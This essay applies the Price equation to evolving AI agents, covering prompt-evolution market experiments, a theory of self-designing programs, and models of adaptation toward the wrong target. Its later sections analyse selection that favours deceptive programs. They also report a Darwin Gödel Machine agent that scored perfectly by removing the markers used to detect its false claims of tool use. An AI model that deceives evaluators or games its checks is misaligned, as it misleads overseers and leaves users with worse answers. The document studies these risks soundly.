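George Price derived the equation in London around 1970. It applies to any measurable trait in a population whose members leave copies, for instance how often an agent answers correctly. If z is the trait and w is fitness, meaning the number of copies an individual leaves, then the average of z changes from one generation to the next by

Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄.

Here w̄ is the average fitness, E is the average over the population, and Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies. The covariance term, Cov(w, z), is the effect of selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. The Δz term is the effect of copying, which is zero if copies are faithful.

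Suppose a company runs three types of agent and makes more copies of those that cost less to run.

| Type | Share | Fitness | Accuracy | Share after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Hasty | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.42 |

The average fitness is 0.95, so each type's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by 0.95. Average accuracy falls from 0.59 to about 0.41. The equation gives the same result, since the covariance of −0.1755 divided by 0.95 is a change of −0.185. Average accuracy falls because the company chose cheap agents, and the cheap agents in this population were inaccurate. Nobody selected against accuracy, and no individual agent became less accurate.

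If whoever copies the agents also edits them so that every copy is 0.1 more accurate than its original, the copying term is +0.1 and average accuracy falls by only 0.085. With edits that added 0.185, it would not fall. Directed variation can therefore hide the effect of selection from someone who watches only the average, which combines the two effects.

If the trait is fitness itself and copying is faithful, the equation reduces to the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. A variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall. This result is a version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the example, average fitness rises from 0.95 to 1.29 in the same generation that accuracy collapses.

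The equation covers learning and culture as well as genes, as *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* points out, so it applies to agents that inherit prompts instead of DNA. But it is an identity, true of every population by arithmetic, and it does not explain why fitness and a trait are correlated. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, recommends it as a general theory of selection more than as a way to predict change. Price himself was disappointed with it by 1973. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he complained that it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population. In the example of the three agents, the selection pressure is the company's preference for cheap agents, but accuracy fell only because this population had no agent that was both cheap and accurate. An experiment is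 needed to find out whether real populations of agents are like that.

### Two markets for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, studied populations of 20 agents. The agents all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and the numbers changed between rounds.

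Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but it paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) it wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. The program replaced each one by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". The instruction did not mention the market or any aim. The agents did not know the payment rule, had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not have planned how to make a profit.

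A third, neutral condition had no money. The program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of random members of the population. Like the neutral shadow that Bedau and Packard used to recognise adaptation, this showed what would happen without selection. The researchers ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left, of 20 |
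|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

The token market is a real case of the three-agent example. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, and the correlation was about as strong in the neutral condition, so selection did not create it. It arises because language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, and Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the separate thinking mode where Claude could otherwise have done this. An agent that saves tokens therefore usually skips the steps.

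Because the heritable material is English, anyone can read what evolved. Late prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. In the token market, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another made silence mandatory. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder.

The payment rules explain why selection was so harsh. In the accuracy market, an agent breaks even at 80 per cent accuracy, so the starting population, at 37 per cent, was losing about 215 units per agent per round. The final population, at 94 per cent, was making about 70. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens. The average agent at first lost about 209 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in five rounds. After 25 rounds it was still losing 60, so selection for brevity had evidently not finished when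 the experiment ended.

### How much of this was selection?

Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, from 38 to 67 per cent, though nothing there favoured accurate agents. In the Price equation, random removal makes the covariance term zero on average, so a consistent trend has to come from copying. Claude may tend to write prompts that invite more elaborate answers, whatever it is rewriting them for.

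Pilgrim and colleagues found that this rise was not statistically significant after correcting for twelve tests (p = 0.117, or 0.039 before the correction). With only ten runs, the lack of significance is weak evidence that there was no drift. The 29-point rise is about half the 57-point rise in the accuracy market, so it would be a mistake to credit selection with all of the latter. Subtracting one rise from the other would not give a reliable estimate of selection's effect either, because the neutral populations replaced two agents a round and the accuracy market only 0.74, so prompts in the neutral condition had been rewritten more. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition (p = 0.041), but token use was not (p = 0.212).

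The collapse in the token market is much stronger evidence. Selection there reduced accuracy to 10 per cent even though it had to work against whatever drift existed, while populations without selection ended at 67 per cent.

By the definitions used for AlphaEvolve and similar systems, selection in this experiment is artificial rather than natural, and the experiment belongs to the breeder scenario. The researchers wrote the payment rule, and their program removed the bankrupt agents and chose parents from the richest five. No agent copied itself. The paper presents selection as emerging from the market instead of from a specified fitness function, but it also concedes that the design is akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function, which seems right.

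Boudry and Friederich argue against Hendrycks that people who control reproduction can breed AI for the traits they want, as they bred dogs. In the token market, people controlled reproduction completely but got agents that gave useless answers, because they had priced one trait and ignored another that came with it. Pilgrim and colleagues compare these agents to the selfish AIs that Hendrycks predicts. The comparison is loose because the agents gain no influence over anybody, but they do get copied while giving useless answers to the people who pay for them.

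A defender of breeding could reply that no sensible customer pays 100 units for a wrong answer. This is a fair objection to the token market as a picture of the economy. Suppose an agent had to pay for tokens and for mistakes at the same time. Using the final averages from the two markets, a careful agent writes 443 tokens and is wrong 6 per cent of the time, while a silent one writes 160 and is wrong 90 per cent of the time. The careful agent does better if

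0.84 × fine > 283,

or if the fine exceeds about 337 units. The fine of 500 from the accuracy market would have been enough. Nobody has run this mixed market, which the researchers suggest as a follow-up, but the calculation indicates that the collapse depends on customers who cannot or do not check the answers. Such customers are common. People ask AI systems for summaries of documents they will never read and for advice they cannot judge, and nearly every provider has a reason to save tokens.

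The experiment also used only one model and one kind of problem, and the researchers had used a pilot to adjust the population size, the number of rounds and the instruction for rewriting prompts. They claim only that the experiment shows this can happen, and it does show that.

### Agents that know they are competing

An earlier paper, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), tested whether selection could produce a trait people would want, cooperation. Twelve agents play a game in which each starts with 10 units. In every round, the program pairs the agents at random, and one agent in each pair may give some of its units to the other, who receives double the amount. If Ann gives Bob 5 units in the first round, she has 5 left and he has 20, which raises their total from 20 to 25. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents then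 read the survivors' strategies, write their own and join the next game. This continues for ten generations.

Selection seems to favour meanness here, because an agent that takes and never gives will end up richer than its partners. The agents never meet the same partner twice, so they cannot return favours. What they can do is look at how a partner has treated others. In theory, agents that give only to the generous can resist free riders as long as

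q × b > c,

where c is the cost of a gift, b is its value to the recipient, and q is the probability of knowing the recipient's record. The game sets b at twice c and tells donors about the recipient's past behaviour, so the condition holds. But the arrangement has a weakness. Agents that give to everybody do just as well as the discriminating ones while there is nobody to punish, and if they become common, free riders can return.

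Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored significantly higher than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored higher than those of GPT-4o. The Claude agents developed increasingly elaborate rules for punishing free riders, some of which depended on how a recipient's own recipients had treated others. When agents could pay to punish someone, Claude populations used this to score even higher, but the other two did not. GPT-4o populations became less trusting over the generations. Results also varied a good deal between runs of the same model, depending on the strategies the agents happened to start with.

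The Price equation gives reason to be cautious about concluding that selection produced cooperation here, in contrast to the useless answers it produced in the token market. The agents were told that their goal was to have the most units and that the best half would survive, and each newcomer was shown six successful strategies before writing its own. Claude might write more generous or more elaborate strategies after reading such examples even if the survivors had been chosen at random. As Pilgrim and colleagues mention, Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design cannot rule this out. A neutral control with random survivors would have measured this effect.

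The experiment is better evidence that the outcome of selection depends on the model, because all three populations faced the same rule and moved in different directions. The ranking matters little now, since developers have replaced these 2024 models. But a regulator or a company could not have predicted the three outcomes from the rules of the game.

### A tree of self-designed programs

In both experiments, a copy closely resembled its parent, or at least had read its parent's strategy. But an AI system that designs its successor from scratch could produce one that is almost nothing like itself. Harris (2026) studies what selection does in that case in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*.

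Even in biology, the fittest type does not always win. A genotype that reproduces very fast but has mostly feeble mutants can lose to a slower one whose mutants are nearly as fit as it is. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, called "survival of the flattest". The fitness of a type's descendants can therefore matter more than its own, especially if every generation is redesigned.

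Harris represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree of programs. Each program's code determines the probabilities of the successors it proposes, and people cannot set these probabilities. People control only fitness, which is how much computing each program gets for running its successors. The process never returns to an earlier program, whereas DNA mutations can be reversed.

A program's long-run success then depends on what he calls its lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the size of a program's lineage after s generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is the limit of

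Z(s)^(1/s)

as s grows, which is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but designs a line of successors with a fitness of 1, while program B and all its successors have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation A's lineage is twice as large as B's. After three, B's has overtaken it, and after ten, B's descendants make up 95 per cent of the two lineages. A has an exponent of 1 and B of 1.5, so A's lineage was bound to lose from the start. (Some lineages fluctuate so wildly that the limit does not exist, and Harris uses upper and lower limits for those.)

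Fitness need not rise in this model. The simplest counterexample is a tree with a single branch, where each program designs one successor that is slightly worse than itself. Fisher's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes faithful copying. With only one program in each generation, there is no variance for selection to act on, so the whole change is in the copying term. Even an intelligent program might design a worse successor by mistake, and a temporary loss can also be a step towards something better, as it was in the Avida lineage that evolved EQU.

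Harris then looks for a condition that guarantees improvement. Suppose a program has a fitness of 2 but is a poor designer, and nine tenths of its successors do not work at all. Its rival has a fitness of 1 and always reproduces itself exactly. If the working tenth are just as fit as their parent and just as bad at designing, the fitter program's lineage shrinks to a fifth of its size each generation (2 × 0.1 = 0.2) and eventually disappears.

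Now suppose that the successful tenth are "locked" copies, which produce only exact copies of themselves. They start at 0.2 units, double every generation, and outnumber the rival lineage by the fourth generation. Harris proves more generally that if every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, and fitness has an upper bound, then the population's average fitness converges on the highest value that any reachable program has or approaches.

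The drawback of this guarantee is that the share of locked copies approaches 100 per cent. Nearly every program then only copies itself, so the population stalls, though near the best fitness available. The guarantee fails if fitness has no upper bound, because a new program may be so fit that its successors far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, and a large part of those successors may be useless.

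### When does selection favour deception?

High fitness is good for people only if fitness measures what they want. Harris considers the case in which people decide how much computing a program gets by judging how useful it seems, so that

fitness = contribution of real capability + contribution of deception.

He assumes that capability and deception vary independently and that a deceptive program is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, only a program with the maximum of both reaches the highest fitness, 12. Under the locking condition and with bounded fitness, the population therefore converges on programs that are both the most capable and the most deceptive, so people who select for usefulness get very capable programs that deceive them.

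The theorem's conclusion depends on the assumption that deception gives agents an advantage. If evaluators catch deceivers often enough and cut the deceivers' computing resources, deception becomes a net disadvantage, and the same theorem implies that selection favours honesty. This is a mathematical version of the old disagreement between Hendrycks and his critics about penalties. The theorem cannot settle it, because the answer depends on how good the evaluators are.

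Harris provisionally recommends tying reproduction to objective tests and leaving out human judgment. He claims only that this would remove the advantage of fooling people, not that it would stop programs from exploiting flaws in the tests. The token market shows that removing this advantage may not help much. Token counts are objective, and no agent could deceive anyone about them, yet accuracy fell to 10 per cent, which human judges would have noticed by glancing at the answers.

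If a program's expected usefulness depends smoothly on its fitness and stays within limits, average usefulness converges as fitness does. But if a single bad program can do unlimited harm, a population with excellent average fitness can still have a disastrous expected outcome, even when such programs are rare.

### Learning, searching and the wrong target

How fast all this happens depends on how much of the improvement comes from selection and how much from the agents themselves. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three cases in a model with only two actions, a and b. In each generation, action a succeeds with probability p and otherwise b does. Individuals that choose the successful action have m offspring and the rest have none. If a fraction f of a lineage chooses a, its average growth, in logarithms, is

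log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is highest when f = p. A lineage that always picks the likelier action grows faster for a while, but it dies out the first time the other action succeeds. The growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong f is

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Suppose p has been 0.4 for a long time and suddenly becomes 0.6. Nearly everybody still behaves according to the old value and loses 0.081 per generation. One individual in 10,000 already has the right behaviour. Lo and Zhao count the generations until the population has cut its loss to 1 per cent of what it was:

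| Mechanism | How behaviour changes | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Not at all, so the rare lineage has to spread | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Each generation learns a tenth of what it still has wrong and passes this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | The agent also tries a random change that corrects up to half of the error | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | The same, keeping the best of ten | 3.9 |

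The Darwinian population adapts slowly because a rare type has to become common, and it would take longer if that type were even rarer. If nobody had the right behaviour at the start, the population would never adapt, since the model has no mutation. Learning removes this dependence on the starting mix of types. But weak learning can make adaptation slower than no learning. If each generation corrects only a hundredth of its error, adaptation takes 223 generations, because the learners improve just enough to slow the spread of the lineage that had the right behaviour from the start.

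Each extra variant helps less than the one before. Going from one variant to ten saves only slightly more than two generations, and twenty variants still need about 3.7 generations. If each attempt uses resources, an agent should therefore stop after some number of attempts. In this model, it should make fewer attempts on harder problems, because even the best attempt achieves little on them.

The ranking in the table follows partly from Lo and Zhao's assumption that learning and every attempted change move behaviour in the right direction, with only the distance uncertain. Language models that edit programs are less reliable than that. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the models often restored code that the same lineage had deleted.

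Suppose p is 0.6 but the evaluator compares variants with some other target. The agents then converge on the wrong behaviour, even though their scores improve exactly as fast as they would with the right target. Testing more variants does not make the final error any larger, but the agents reach it sooner and score better along the way, so the developers have less time and less reason to suspect a problem.

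How bad this is depends on the target. With a target of 0.5, the agents end up better off, with their loss falling from 0.081 to 0.020. With a target of 0.2, their loss rises to 0.38, nearly five times what it was before they started improving.

Natural selection can correct the error in this model, because reproduction depends on what really happens and not on the evaluator. The rare individuals who behaved correctly from the start ignore the evaluator and eventually take over. This happens quickly if the evaluator is grossly wrong, because those who follow it do very badly, but it can take a very long time if the evaluator is only slightly wrong. Starting from one in 10,000, the individuals who ignore it would need fewer than 30 generations to reach half the population if the target were 0.2, but about 450 if it were 0.5.

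Lo and Zhao cite a real case of a wrong target from the Darwin Gödel Machine. One agent was supposed to stop falsely claiming that it had used tools. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect such claims.

### Which assumptions hold outside the models?

Each of these results depends on conditions that current AI development meets only in part.

| Assumption | Needed for | Does it hold? |
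|---|---|---|
| People copy successful agents along with their prompts | The market experiment | Yes, for prompts and agent templates |
| Wrong answers cost the agent nothing | The collapse in accuracy | Only where customers don't check |
| AI systems design their successors | Harris's tree | Partly, since systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine edit their own code but not the language model |
| Every design has some chance of leaving exact copies that go on reproducing | Guaranteed improvement | Copying is easy, but developers retire old versions |
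| Designs never merge | Harris's tree | No, since users merge open-weight models |
| Every attempted change is in the right direction | The speeds in Lo and Zhao's table | No |
| Some lineage behaves correctly and ignores the evaluator | Correction by selection | Nobody ensures it |

The locking condition is more realistic than it sounds, because software is easy to copy exactly and the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its old agents in an archive. But a stored file is not a locked copy in Harris's sense, because his copies must keep receiving computing power in proportion to their fitness. A company that moves all its customers to a new model and switches off the old one no longer meets the theorem's conditions, even if it keeps the old model's weights.

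Harris's model also gives every program a fixed fitness, but a real agent's value depends on what its competitors can do and what customers want. In the donor game, the value of generosity depended on who else was playing. Harris says he leaves out communication, alliances and strategic responses between AIs. These features produced most of the interesting behaviour in Tierra.

The most doubtful assumption behind correction by selection is that some lineage stays outside the faulty evaluation, as the one that rescues the population does in Lo and Zhao's model. If competing developers all tune their agents to the same benchmarks, there may be no such lineage, and selection would have nothing correct to spread. To maintain one, someone would have to keep funding agents that score worse than the rest, without being able to prove from the scores that they are better.
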